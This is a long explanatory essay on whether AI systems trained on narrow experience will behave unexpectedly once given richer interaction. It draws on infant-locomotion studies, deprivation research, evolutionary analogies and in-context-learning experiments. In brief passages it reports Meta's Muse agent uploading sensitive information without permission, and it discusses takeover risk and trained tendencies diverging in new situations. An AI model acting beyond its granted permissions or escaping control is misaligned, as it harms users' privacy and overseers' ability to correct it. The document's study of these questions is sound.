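# Whether AI systems trained on narrow experience will behave in surprising new ways when they interact more richly with the world

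## What exactly is being claimed?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large neural networks, as do the AI agents that companies now build to carry out tasks over many steps. A neural network is a web of simple calculating units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine how it responds to an input. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them example by example until the network does well at some task. What a system can do therefore depends heavily on its experience, which here means everything it has learned from, including recorded text and images, simulated tasks and the results of its own actions.

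So far most of that experience has been a record of what people wrote, drew or filmed. Some researchers and commentators conclude that today's systems are a poor guide to later ones. A system that has mostly read about the world may behave quite differently, they argue, once it has a body, tasks that last for months, other agents to deal with, or the means to go on learning. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave the thought its best-known image when he compared present AI to a tiger cub. Written out in full, the argument has five premises, the fourth of which is meant to follow from the first three:

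1. The experience of today's AI systems is narrow in a way that matters.
2. Which behaviours a learner shows depends on the range of its experience, and some behaviours appear only once that range passes a threshold.
3. Developers are giving AI systems wider experience.
4. So these systems will behave in ways that observation of present systems does not predict.
5. Some of that behaviour could be dangerous.

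No single text states all five premises, and not all the writers who supply them endorse the conclusion. Premises 1 and 3, and much of 2, appear in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), an essay by two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that makes rewarded actions more likely. Silver and Sutton are mainly enthusiastic, but a few paragraphs on risk bear on premise 5. The threshold in premise 2 comes from studies of language models that gained abilities as they grew. Premise 4 comes mainly from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, and from an explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

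The essayist Venkatesh Rao is sceptical of fears about vastly superhuman AI, but he in effect accepts premise 1. He thinks these fears rest on a mistake about computing power, because the real difficulty lies in coping with what he calls "worldlike experiences". His argument is reassuring only as long as AI systems lack such experiences, and premise 3 holds that developers have begun to supply them.

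### How a language model learns, and from what

A language model begins with random weights. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, developers give it text and have it repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation a little more likely. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples, including pictures and audio as well as text, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In CSET's example, the model learns that apples grow on trees because this helps it make predictions, without any programmer entering the fact.

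Pre-training yields a model that continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data, such as good answers to questions. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Sometimes the score reflects the preferences of human raters, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer instead. Finally, developers add software around the model, including filters, web access, and "scaffolding" that lets it plan and use tools. Neither this software nor ordinary use changes the weights, which change again only if the developer trains the model further.

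A model's experience therefore includes an enormous record of human speech and action, plus a lot of practice on exercises. Silver and Sutton think this experience is still limited. Episodes are short, and little carries over from one to the next. The model mostly reads and writes text. Its reward usually comes from a person who judges an action before anyone has seen the results. For example, an expert rates a piece of health advice, but nobody measures whether the patient got better.

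"Narrow" is still an odd word for a system that has read far more than any person could, across a wide range of subjects. Part of the complaint has also become dated since April 2025. Developers now widely train models by having them write programs, running those programs, and basing the reward on what happens. Models trained largely on text can also solve some unfamiliar problems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 66% on the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of reasoning in situations that a model has not met before, compared with 7.8% for the company's previous best model.

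A narrower claim still holds, which is that models have had very little experience of acting with lasting consequences. A person who signs a bad lease lives with it for a year, but a model that blunders in a training exercise gets a low score and starts the next exercise afresh. It has read many accounts of long projects, debts and broken promises, but has never been bound for months by something it did earlier. Premise 1 is therefore a fair description of present training. It is harder to say whether this gap matters, since reading can replace a good deal of first-hand experience, as it does for people who learn about bankruptcy without going bankrupt.

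### Three things that "richer interaction" can mean

Forecasts that AI will "interact more richly with the world" conflate three different changes, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

Wider training means training a system on more varied data, tasks or environments than before. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. Its reinforcement learning procedure then generated a hundred million more through trial and error with software that checks proofs, and it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The new experience changed the system's weights before anyone put it to use. That experience was also unusually tidy, because it came from a single field in which software can check proofs without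 error.

Someone can also place a model in richer surroundings without changing its weights, exposing it to more tools, people, agents or events than its testers tried. For instance, a company might test a model in a chat window and then connect it to a customer's email. Any new behaviour that follows was already possible given the weights, and the surroundings brought it out. The effect can be large. GPT-6 Astra scored 66% on ARC-AGI-3, but 99.9% when its testers gave it a better set of tools.

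With learning in use, the system's weights keep changing after release in response to its experience. Silver and Sutton imagine a health agent that follows its user's sleep, activity and diet for many months and adjusts its advice to the trends it finds. This agent is an example only if its weights change, since Silver and Sutton also count adaptation without weight changes as learning. No mass-market assistant is known to update its weights this way. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Learning in use makes behaviour harder to predict than the other two changes do, because tests before release are run on weights that will later change.

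### The personal agents of 2026

Premise 3 is the easiest to check. Meta launched a personal agent named Muse on 8 September 2026. Each Muse has its own cloud computer and browser, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). It can fill in forms and negotiate for its owner, keeps working after the owner closes the app, and makes unprompted suggestions based on details the owner mentioned once. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. Infobae's *Meta ve en Muse el impulsor de la superinteligencia personal* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on his aim of having billions of Muses work together in a network. Other agents would then be a large part of what each Muse deals with.

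OpenAI announced its own agents, Dots, on 29 September. A Dot also has a cloud computer and a browser, and it can pass tasks to subagents (Mint, *OpenAI Dots vs Meta Muse*). It can reach more than 4,000 apps, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). At first, only subscribers paying $100 a month or more could have one. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to those paying $20 (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

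These products are mainly a case of richer surroundings. Both companies say their products learn, Muse from conversations and a Dot from feedback, but what they describe looks like stored memory. A user must delete a Dot to clear what it has retained, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. That would make little sense if the lessons were stored in weights that millions of customers share.

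What agents encounter in people's inboxes this year can become training data for later models, though. OpenAI may use the activity of Dots on personal plans to improve its models, depending on the user's settings, and Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* found that the equivalent setting in Muse was on by default.

Muse is supposed to ask before it sends an email or buys anything, and a second agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, has to approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site. Premise 3 is still true, but so far the two companies have mostly widened where models act. It is less clear how much they have widened what the models learn from, and premise 2 is about learning.

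### Two senses of "emergent"

People who expect surprises from AI often say that new behaviour will "emerge", a word with two common meanings. In the older sense, a property of a whole system is emergent if it is hard to predict from the parts, as an ant colony's behaviour is hard to predict from single ants. CSET points out that everything a neural network can do is emergent in this sense, because developers design only the network's structure and training procedure and find out afterwards what it can do. The newer sense, which took hold in 2022, covers abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, with three-digit addition as the usual example. The term usually also implies that these abilities appear suddenly and without warning, though researchers still dispute how sudden the change is.

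The argument requires more than the older meaning, behaviour that nobody designed, but less than the newer one, a sudden jump in ability. Undesigned behaviour is normal for this technology and is no reason for special alarm. A sudden jump would be enough to cause surprise, but it isn't necessary, because an ability can grow steadily while nobody measures it.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to both usages. They would reserve the word for cases where a network succeeds at a task by forming new and simpler internal representations, and they think "learning" or "compression" is adequate for most of what others call emergence. But one of their distinctions supports the first half of premise 2. They separate emergence in physics, where complex behaviour arises from many simple parts following simple rules, from "knowledge-in" emergence in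 brains, economies and language models, where it arises from complex inputs or environments. If a model takes its structure from its environment, a different environment should produce a different structure. The usual evidence for the second half, the threshold, comes from models with more weights, data and computing power. It does not establish that there is also a threshold as the *variety* of experience increases.

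There is also a gap between premises 1 to 3 and premise 4, because behaviour can change greatly and still be predictable. An airline knows roughly how a trainee's behaviour will change between the simulator and the cockpit, because thousands of trainees have made the same move. Premise 4 requires that we know too little about AI to make similar predictions. Bengio and colleagues lean that way, judging in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* that it is often difficult, even for developers, to predict how models will acquire new capabilities. CSET describes more mixed results from attempts at prediction. Researchers' forecasts in 2021 badly underestimated the following year's models on certain tasks, but forecasts made in 2022 were much more accurate.

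Testing a finished model does not close the gap either, because a test can show that a model has an ability but can rarely show that it lacks one. Some time after developers had trained their models, users found that asking them to "think step by step" made them much better at mathematics. Bengio and colleagues also report that models are often less useful in practice than their test scores suggest. Such shortfalls satisfy premise 4 as well as hidden abilities do, but most of them do not support premise 5.

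### What a system can do and what it tends to do

"Behaviour" in premises 4 and 5 covers both a system's abilities, meaning what it can do, and its dispositions, meaning what it tends to do or aim at when it has several options. These can change separately. In December, OpenAI said that Dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, as PYMNTS reported. This was a change of disposition, because a Dot could send the same emails as before but stopped to ask less often.

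Both new abilities and new tendencies can be dangerous. CSET gives the example of a model that suddenly became able to find and exploit critical software flaws, which would be harder to handle than one that improved by visible steps. Models have since become very good at this. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a demanding cybersecurity test, according to Fortune. Its predecessor had already scored 78.5%, so at least that last gain built on an existing ability. Such an ability is dangerous even in a system with no troubling tendencies, because a person can ask the system to use it.

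Meta employees who tested the Muse agent before launch reported that it had uploaded sensitive information without permission, according to internal posts seen by Reuters and described in NDTV's *Meta Rolls Out Muse, But Not Everyone Is Sure About Privacy* (2026). Uploading files is part of the agent's job, but here it did so unasked. The posts do not establish why, and a misread instruction would explain it as well as a settled tendency would. Still, a chatbot without access to anyone's files could not have made this mistake.

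Silver and Sutton accept that, in the longer run, agents that pursue distant goals on their own give people fewer chances to step in, and that systems that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They also find some reassurance in how these agents learn. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour distresses people and change course, where a fixed system would carry on. Its developers could gradually correct a badly chosen reward. Experience of the physical world also takes time to gather, which might slow progress, since a drug trial, for example, cannot finish overnight. This delay would affect agents that learn through laboratories or robots much more than agents that learn through a web browser.

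## Is a present-day model like an immature mind?

People have compared today's AI systems to the young of a species for quite different purposes, and some of these comparisons do little to support the five-premise argument. The comparison makes the narrowness of present AI's experience sound most worrying because infants change greatly as they grow, and an observer who had only met infants could not guess what adults do.

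### From the child machine to the tiger cub

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, estimated that about sixty people might be able to program a computer to pass for an adult in conversation in fifty years, if they never had to throw any work away. To save labour, he proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind instead, and then educating it. He thought this would be easier because a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets.

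Rewards and punishments would play a part in the machine's education, but each one carries very little information. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing its words, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before getting it right. So the machine would also need instruction in some kind of language. Modern developers similarly combine the two, training models on an enormous quantity of text first and using rewards afterwards.

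Turing did not think a child machine needed a body. It might lack legs and perhaps eyes, but he cited Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, as evidence that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate with each other. He also saw a case for giving a machine the best sense organs money could buy, and thought researchers should try both approaches.

Turing gives more support to the idea that AI will surprise us. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He also thought a machine could be unpredictable even if it was not developing. He had set up a small program on the computer at Manchester that replied to any sixteen-digit number with another. He defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would respond to a number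 not yet tried.

Turing proposed building a child machine, and some of the people who still want to build one deny that language models qualify. *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2025) quotes the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, who calls a machine that starts like a baby and learns like a child AI's "oldest dream". In his view, today's AI starts out very dumb and becomes very smart, whereas people are intelligent about simple things from the start and build on that. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, also appeals to Turing's child machine. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that Sutton's version has no giant first stage of imitating web pages and never stops learning.

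Geoffrey Hinton compares AI to a tiger cub as a warning, not as a proposal for how to build it. Nolan, in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reports the comparison from a 2025 television interview. Hinton said that people today are like the owner of a very cute cub, and that they should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. He put the chance of AI taking control at 10% to 20%, which he called a "wild guess", and said the cub was the best way to understand the danger "emotionally".

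The tiger cub image makes one sound point, that gentle behaviour in a weak creature is poor evidence of how it will behave when it is strong, but it doesn't support premise 2. A cub that spends its first year in a living room has very narrow experience of the world, yet it still grows into a tiger, because what makes it dangerous is mostly inherited. Its owner also knows what to expect because people have met many adult tigers, whereas nobody has met the adult form of a language model, if it has one. Calling present AI a tiger cub rather than a kitten assumes an answer to the question in dispute, although Hinton's "unless" still has force for an owner who can't tell which animal they have.

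### Kittens, crawling infants and drop-offs

Evidence that a new kind of interaction can change behaviour has to come from experiments on real young animals and children. The classic experiment is Richard Held and Alan Hein's, published in 1963 as *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*. They kept ten pairs of kittens in the dark for most of each day. For about three hours a day, one kitten in each pair walked around inside a striped cylinder, while a system of bars moved its partner, sitting in a small hanging box, through the same turns. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

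The kittens that walked learned to reach out a paw when the experimenters lowered them towards a surface, and they avoided an apparent drop. The kittens that rode did neither reliably. Seeing the world had not been enough to teach them to guide their bodies by sight, but they behaved normally after two days of moving freely in a lit room.

A neural network that learns from film is much like the kitten in the box, since somebody else's movements determine what it sees. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University reported training such a network on video recorded by one child. According to the Irish Times, an Australian boy, Sam, wore a camera on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and the 61 hours of video covered about 1% of his waking life. The network was trained to match 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances. It then classified 22 visual concepts,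 such as "ball", with 61.6% accuracy.

So a passive record was enough for the network to learn some words, from very little data compared with what commercial models use. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik replied that the network may have benefited from Sam's exploring and socialising, though it could do neither itself. Her point fits the kitten result. Vong and colleagues tested whether the network could match names to things, whereas the riding kittens failed at using sight to guide their actions.

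Human infants are a closer parallel for the claim that new interaction brings new behaviour. Before they crawl, and for a short time afterwards, babies will happily go over the edge of a bed. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) says that, according to mothers, babies avoid drop-offs within two to four weeks of starting to crawl. Psychologists study this change with a "visual cliff", a large table with a transparent top. A patterned surface lies just under the top on one side and four feet below it on the other, so that the baby seems to be looking over an edge.

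Age alone does not explain the change. In *Early Experience and Emotional Development* (1992), Joseph Campos, Bennett Bertenthal and Rosanne Kermoian summarised four studies. Among infants of the same age, those who had moved about by themselves were wary of heights, while the others were not. Time in a baby walker had the same effect as crawling. One infant with an orthopaedic disability showed no wariness while unable to move about. Whether infants began to crawl early or late, how long they had been crawling predicted their avoidance, and their age did not.

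In those comparisons, babies who moved early might have differed in some other way, so researchers later ran a randomised experiment. They took babies who could not yet crawl and gave some of them a motorised cart to drive with a joystick. The training lasted 15 days, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Babies Learn to Fear Heights*. Afterwards, the drivers' hearts sped up more over the deep side of the cliff than over the shallow side, and this difference was larger than in babies without a cart.

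Anderson and colleagues also propose an explanation for this. When a person moves forward, the scene streams past at the edges of the visual field. A carried baby may be facing in any direction, so the streaming has no regular relation to the direction of travel. A baby who crawls or drives a cart usually looks ahead, and learns to use the streaming to sense its own movement and keep its balance. At the brink of a drop, the nearest surfaces are suddenly far away, so the streaming nearly stops and the baby loses a cue it has come to depend on. In the cart experiment, only the drivers who had become more responsive to the streaming showed more signs of wariness.

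Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University, and her colleagues accept that experience matters here but deny that the babies become afraid. SRCD's *Infants' Avoidance of Drop-Off Reflects Specific Motor Ability, Not Fear* (2012) describes a study by Adolph and Kari Kretch in which about 50 children faced a real drop of adjustable height, with an experimenter ready to catch them. Experienced 12-month-old crawlers refused drops too big for them to crawl down, but children of the same age who had just learned to walk tried to walk over the edge, even at the maximum height of 90 centimetres. Experienced 18-month-old walkers wouldn't walk down a risky drop, but many went down it backwards or scooted, which a frightened child would not do.

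Adolph concludes that babies learn what their bodies can manage in one posture, then have to learn it again for the next. She told The World in *Fear of heights seems pretty normal and even sensible* (2015) that if babies were simply afraid of heights, they would not repeat this learning as they sit, crawl, cruise along furniture and walk. She and her co-authors argue in *Fear of Heights in Infants?* that researchers have confused avoidance with fear. LoBue and Adolph (2019), in *Fear in Infancy*, extend the challenge to infants' supposed fear of snakes, spiders and strangers.

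Campos and Adolph disagree about whether experience changes an infant's dispositions or its abilities, a distinction that also applies to AI. On Campos's account, new experience gives the infant a new emotional reaction, and so a new tendency, while on Adolph's it gives the infant a better sense of its own limits, which leads to the avoidance. The heart-rate results favour Campos somewhat, but a faster heartbeat can accompany effort or alertness as well as fear, and Adolph's new walkers are hard to reconcile with a general fear of heights. The new walkers also suggest a less dramatic worry about AI than the tiger cub does. Whatever a child wants, it is at greatest risk when it has just gained a new way to act and has not yet learned the limits of that ability.

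Crawling affects how babies search for hidden objects, as well as how they behave at edges. Babies of eight or nine months often look for a toy where they first found it, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues report a test of infants who were all eight and a half months old. After a three-second delay, 76% of those with at least nine weeks' experience of crawling or using a baby walker looked in the right place, compared with 13% of those who could not yet move around on their own. Seven infants with spina bifida, who began to crawl late, searched correctly 14% of the time before they could crawl and 64% afterwards.

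But babies who dragged themselves along on their bellies did no better than babies who could not move at all, even after up to nine weeks of crawling this way. The researchers attribute this to the effort of belly crawling, which leaves the baby no attention to spare for its surroundings. In another experiment, crawlers kept track of a hidden object much better than other infants after being moved to the far side of a table, but had no advantage when they stayed put and the table turned. The gains depended on what the infants' movement let them notice, and more experience did not help by itself.

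All this supports the first half of premise 2, that the range of a learner's experience affects which behaviours it shows. It is weaker evidence for the threshold. A baby can become wary of a drop within a few weeks, which looks like a jump. But its response to streaming scenery varies by degrees, and the better it responds, the more likely it is to avoid the drop. Some infants also become wary before they can move by themselves, so Anderson and colleagues infer that crawling is the usual route to wariness but not the only one. By the same reasoning, a language model might learn from text some of what a robot would learn from moving about.

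### Experience that comes too late

Studies of deprivation suggest that experience may not have its full effect if it arrives late, although the immature-mind analogy usually assumes that it will. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel deprived young cats and monkeys of normal sight in one eye, the other eye took over the brain regions that the first would have used. Neuroscientists use "sensitive period" for a stretch of development in which experience has an especially strong effect, and reserve "critical period" for cases where missing that experience does permanent damage.

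The best human evidence comes from Romanian institutions, where young children received little individual care. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* (Nelson, Zeanah and Fox, 2019) describes the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which recruited 136 children aged 6 to 31 months. Researchers randomly assigned half of them to foster families, at a time when Romania had very little foster care, and the rest stayed in institutional care. Random assignment matters because families who adopt might otherwise choose the healthier children.

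Foster care helped, and for many abilities it helped more if it began early. Children who moved before the age of two had higher IQs at four and a half than those who moved later. The cutoff was about 15 months for language and about 12 months for physical growth. The foster children's cognitive scores still remained below those of a comparison group, according to *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* Foster care had little effect on attention disorders or most of the skills involved in planning and self-control. Early deprivation did not seem to affect how children processed faces.

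A non-randomised study of 165 Romanian children adopted by British families found a similar pattern. Some of the children had lasting problems, such as severe cognitive impairment or indiscriminate friendliness towards strangers, and nearly all of those had been adopted after six months of age.

Children can sometimes catch up after a late start, though. By ages eight and twelve, the Bucharest children who had moved after their second birthday no longer had lower IQs than those who had moved earlier, and both groups did better than the children who had stayed in institutions. Nelson and colleagues suggest that years in a good family may build alternative routes in the brain, or that deprivation may keep a sensitive period open for longer.

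Artificial networks can show something comparable. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto trained image classifiers on blurred pictures and then switched to sharp ones. If the switch came late, the networks never became as accurate as those that had seen sharp pictures from early on. This shows that later experience does not always make up for a poor start, though these were small networks learning to sort photographs, and the result may not carry over to large language models. Unlike with a child, if early training has limited a model, developers can start again with new random weights and different data.

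Deprivation research offers mixed evidence for the argument about AI. A model trained on text for a long time before it can act might be unable to benefit fully from a body, in which case wider experience would bring fewer surprises than people expect. When late experience does help, it helps some abilities and not others, so a single forecast for a model's behaviour as a whole is likely to be wrong.

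### An infant's brain and a released model

A newborn is far better prepared than Turing's comparison to a blank notebook implies. Karpathy gives the example of a baby zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It could never learn this by twitching its muscles at random, the way a reinforcement learning program starts by trying random actions, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. He thinks that much of what people call learning in animals is maturation, and that the rest is like fine-tuning something already powerful.

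Evolution has prepared human infants for experiences that nearly all of them have, such as being cared for, seeing with both eyes, and moving about. A few weeks of crawling can change an infant so much because the infant's brain evolved in ancestors who also crawled. This preparation also explains the harm to children in the Romanian institutions, who lacked an experience that human development relies on. Nothing in a language model's history has prepared it for a body in this way, so a robot body or a year of continuous work would not complete development that had already begun. Either might still change the model a great deal, but the crawling studies give no reason to expect the change to be fast or to resemble a child's.

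The other large difference is that an infant's brain keeps changing with everything the infant does, while a released model's weights usually stay fixed. Models do adapt within a conversation and can keep notes in files, and Karpathy counts both as a kind of learning that uses text instead of weights. A person who consults a diary every morning can get a lot done this way, but growing up changes the person who reads the diary. Systems whose weights do change in use raise separate problems about the goals they develop.

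A developer's whole series of models resembles a growing child more than any single model does. Each new version may have broader training than the last, so the series can change as the analogy suggests, even though no released model does. Unlike a child's parents, developers can test each version before release, compare it with the previous one, and decide not to release it.

### Ghosts and libraries

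Karpathy concludes that current research is "about summoning ghosts" rather than building animals. By ghosts he means imperfect replicas of humanity, distilled from its documents and then heavily engineered. Pre-training, which he calls "our crappy evolution", gives a language model its starting point, as evolution does for an animal.

Karpathy was replying to Sutton, who reportedly said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost done. Sutton's side can cite AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games and beat AlphaGo, which had first learned from them. Karpathy answers that Go is a small, closed world and that nobody knows how to do the same in a messy one. He puts his uncertainty about this view at double-digit percentages.

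If Karpathy is right, childhood milestones are no guide to what models will do next. Calling models "ghosts" doesn't make them more predictable, however, because people have long experience of how young animals develop but none of how ghosts do. Karpathy thinks further training might make models more like animals, or the two might diverge permanently, as aeroplanes did from birds. In a podcast passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he adds that researchers should be trying to make models a bit more animal-like.

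A more radical objection is that a language model is not any kind of creature. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups such models with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what other people know. A price, for instance, summarizes many facts about who wants what and how hard it is to make, and a buyer can act on the price without knowing any of them. A language model does something similar with text. Someone who asks it for a job application letter is, in effect, drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants.

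On this view, asking what a model will be like when it grows up makes no more sense than asking this about a card catalogue. Farrell and colleagues hold that more data and computing power will not turn such models into intelligent agents, which form new goals and revise their picture of the world in response to evidence, though they allow that other artificial systems might one day do this. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi maintain this position in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), calling it a "category error" to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

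The account is persuasive about where models come from, and its forecast differs from that of the five-premise argument. Because models reproduce the patterns of their training data, Farrell and colleagues expect them to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones. Richer surroundings would then mostly bring out errors rather than hidden powers.

This view is less accurate as a description of what models do now. In March 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models simply sample and generate text and images. But GPT-6 Astra's performance on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 is hard to describe as retrieval, and Meta's employees reported that Muse uploaded private documents without being asked, which goes beyond generating text and images. A system can get nearly all its knowledge from human culture and still act in the world, as people do.

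Even if Farrell and colleagues are right that AI models are cultural technologies, the models may still surprise us, as earlier cultural technologies surprised the societies that adopted them. In their own example, central banks before 2008 watched a few summary figures and missed the instability building up in housing. Surprises of this kind come from what people do with a technology, even one without goals, and tests on a model alone would not reveal them.

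### The comparison with evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a different biological analogy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. They compare AI training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, and in that sense it "trained" humans to reproduce. It produced creatures with appetites, such as a liking for sweet food, that happened to serve reproduction where our ancestors lived. Then people invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Contraception is a starker case, since it lets people satisfy their desire for sex while preventing the reproduction that led selection to favour that desire.

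The comparison with human history has an advantage over the tiger cub comparison because it does not depend on growing up. Human genes changed little between the last hunter-gatherers and the first chemists, while human surroundings and knowledge changed enormously. Training rewards a model for its behaviour during training, and several different tendencies could earn the same reward. If those tendencies produce different behaviour only in situations that training never included, good behaviour during training cannot show which of them the model has. The comparison is therefore relevant to dispositions, about which the crawling studies are ambiguous, and it applies even to a model whose weights never change again.

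Critics reply that natural selection and AI training work on different things. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) that natural selection could adjust only the genome, which sets up how a brain learns. Each brain then learned over its own lifetime, and most of what it learned was lost at death until culture allowed people to pass it on. AI training adjusts a model's weights directly, so Pope thinks it is more like a person's learning within a lifetime than like evolution. He also attributes humanity's sudden rise to the arrival of culture, an advance that language models cannot repeat because they already start with culture.

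Writers disagree about which part of AI development resembles evolution. Turing compared evolution to an experimenter trying one design of child machine after another, Karpathy compares it to pre-training, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to training in general. Turing also noted that the experimenter has an advantage over natural selection, which has to wait for random mutations. An experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it. This helps only with weaknesses that somebody has noticed, and developers can look for weaknesses only in situations that somebody has thought to test.

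Pope's objection weakens the claim that AI will repeat the human story, in which what people came to want broke abruptly from what selection had favoured. It does not refute the more modest point that rewarding behaviour in one set of conditions does not determine behaviour in another. We cannot tell from a single species how far behaviour will diverge between the two. People in modern cities use contraception and artificial sweeteners, but most of them still love their children and step back from high ledges, in surroundings their ancestors never saw. Some inherited tendencies stopped serving their original function while others did not, and the comparison does not let us predict which of a model's tendencies would hold.

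## Why would wider experience produce abilities that narrow experience does not?

Researchers can train the same small neural network many times and vary only the number of different tasks it sees, a controlled test that human evolution doesn't allow. Such experiments, together with some mathematics, are the best support for premise 2. The experiments also complicate it, because the abilities that appear are sometimes temporary and usually easy to predict.

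### Recalling old tasks and solving new ones

A language model can often do a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, such as translating an English word into French after seeing three others with their translations. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights. The model might be working out the task from the examples, or it might only be recognising a task from its training.

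*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to tell these apart. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on linear regression, or fitting a line through noisy points. Each task was a hidden list of eight slopes. To make an example, a program drew eight random inputs, multiplied each by its slope, summed the results and added random noise. The network saw up to 16 examples of a task and had to predict the output of each from the ones before it. The training tasks came from a fixed pool, and the researchers varied its size up to about a million tasks.

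There are two good strategies for this problem, and both have exact formulas. They are easiest to read with one slope per task instead of eight. The recall strategy assumes that the present task is one of those in the pool, and estimates its slope as

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢxⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here the wᵢ are the slopes in the pool, the xⱼ and yⱼ are the inputs and outputs of the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The estimate is an average of the remembered slopes, in which a slope counts for more the better it fits the examples. The general strategy assumes that the slope could be any number, with values near zero the most likely (a normal distribution with variance 1). Statisticians know the result as ridge regression:

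ŵ = Σⱼxⱼyⱼ / (Σⱼxⱼ² + σ²)

This estimate is calculated directly from the examples, and the σ² in the denominator shrinks it towards zero when there are few examples. With eight slopes, the formula becomes ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X is the table of inputs, y is the list of outputs and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose a learner has trained only on the slopes −1 and +1, in equal numbers, with a noise variance of 0.25, and is then given the point x = 1, y = 0.4. A slope of +1 misses this point by 0.6 and gets a weight of exp(−0.72), or 0.487. A slope of −1 misses it by 1.4 and gets a weight of exp(−3.92), or 0.020. The recall strategy therefore gives +1 a probability of 96% and estimates the slope at 0.92, while the general strategy estimates it at 0.4 / 1.25, or 0.32.

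After ten such points, the recall estimate is 1.00 and the general estimate is 0.39. If the true slope is 0.4, the added evidence has made the recall estimate more certain but less accurate. But if the true slope is +1 and the first point was low because of noise, the recall strategy was almost right after one example, while the general strategy was far off. Averaged over the tasks in the pool, recall always does at least as well as the general strategy, so a network that perfectly minimised its training error would use recall however many tasks the pool held.

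With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the trained networks matched the recall strategy, doing well on old tasks and badly on new ones. With larger pools they departed from it, and with tens of thousands of tasks they came very close to ridge regression, even on slopes that were not in their training tasks. Raventós and colleagues put the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training on the same tasks moved a network towards recall. Above it, more training moved the network towards ridge regression and raised its error on the tasks it was training on.

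At any fixed amount of training, performance changed smoothly as the pool of tasks grew. The crossover became steeper with more examples per task, and the researchers infer that it would be a true jump only with infinitely many. So even in the standard demonstration of a threshold, the ability develops gradually as the pool grows, although the effect of further training reverses at the threshold.

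The threshold also depends on the network and the problem. For a smaller network, it fell between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, presumably because the network had less room to store them. When the number of slopes per task rose from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold only doubled each time, although the range of possible tasks grew exponentially. A network can therefore learn to solve a whole family of tasks after training on a tiny sample of them, which supports the argument that wider training will bring abilities nobody trained for.

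The range of training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) uses an angle to measure how wide a range of directions the training tasks cover. Networks could handle tasks far outside that range only once the angle reached about 120 degrees, and using deeper networks or tasks with more slopes did not change this threshold. Training on many similar tasks may therefore produce less general ability than the number of tasks suggests.

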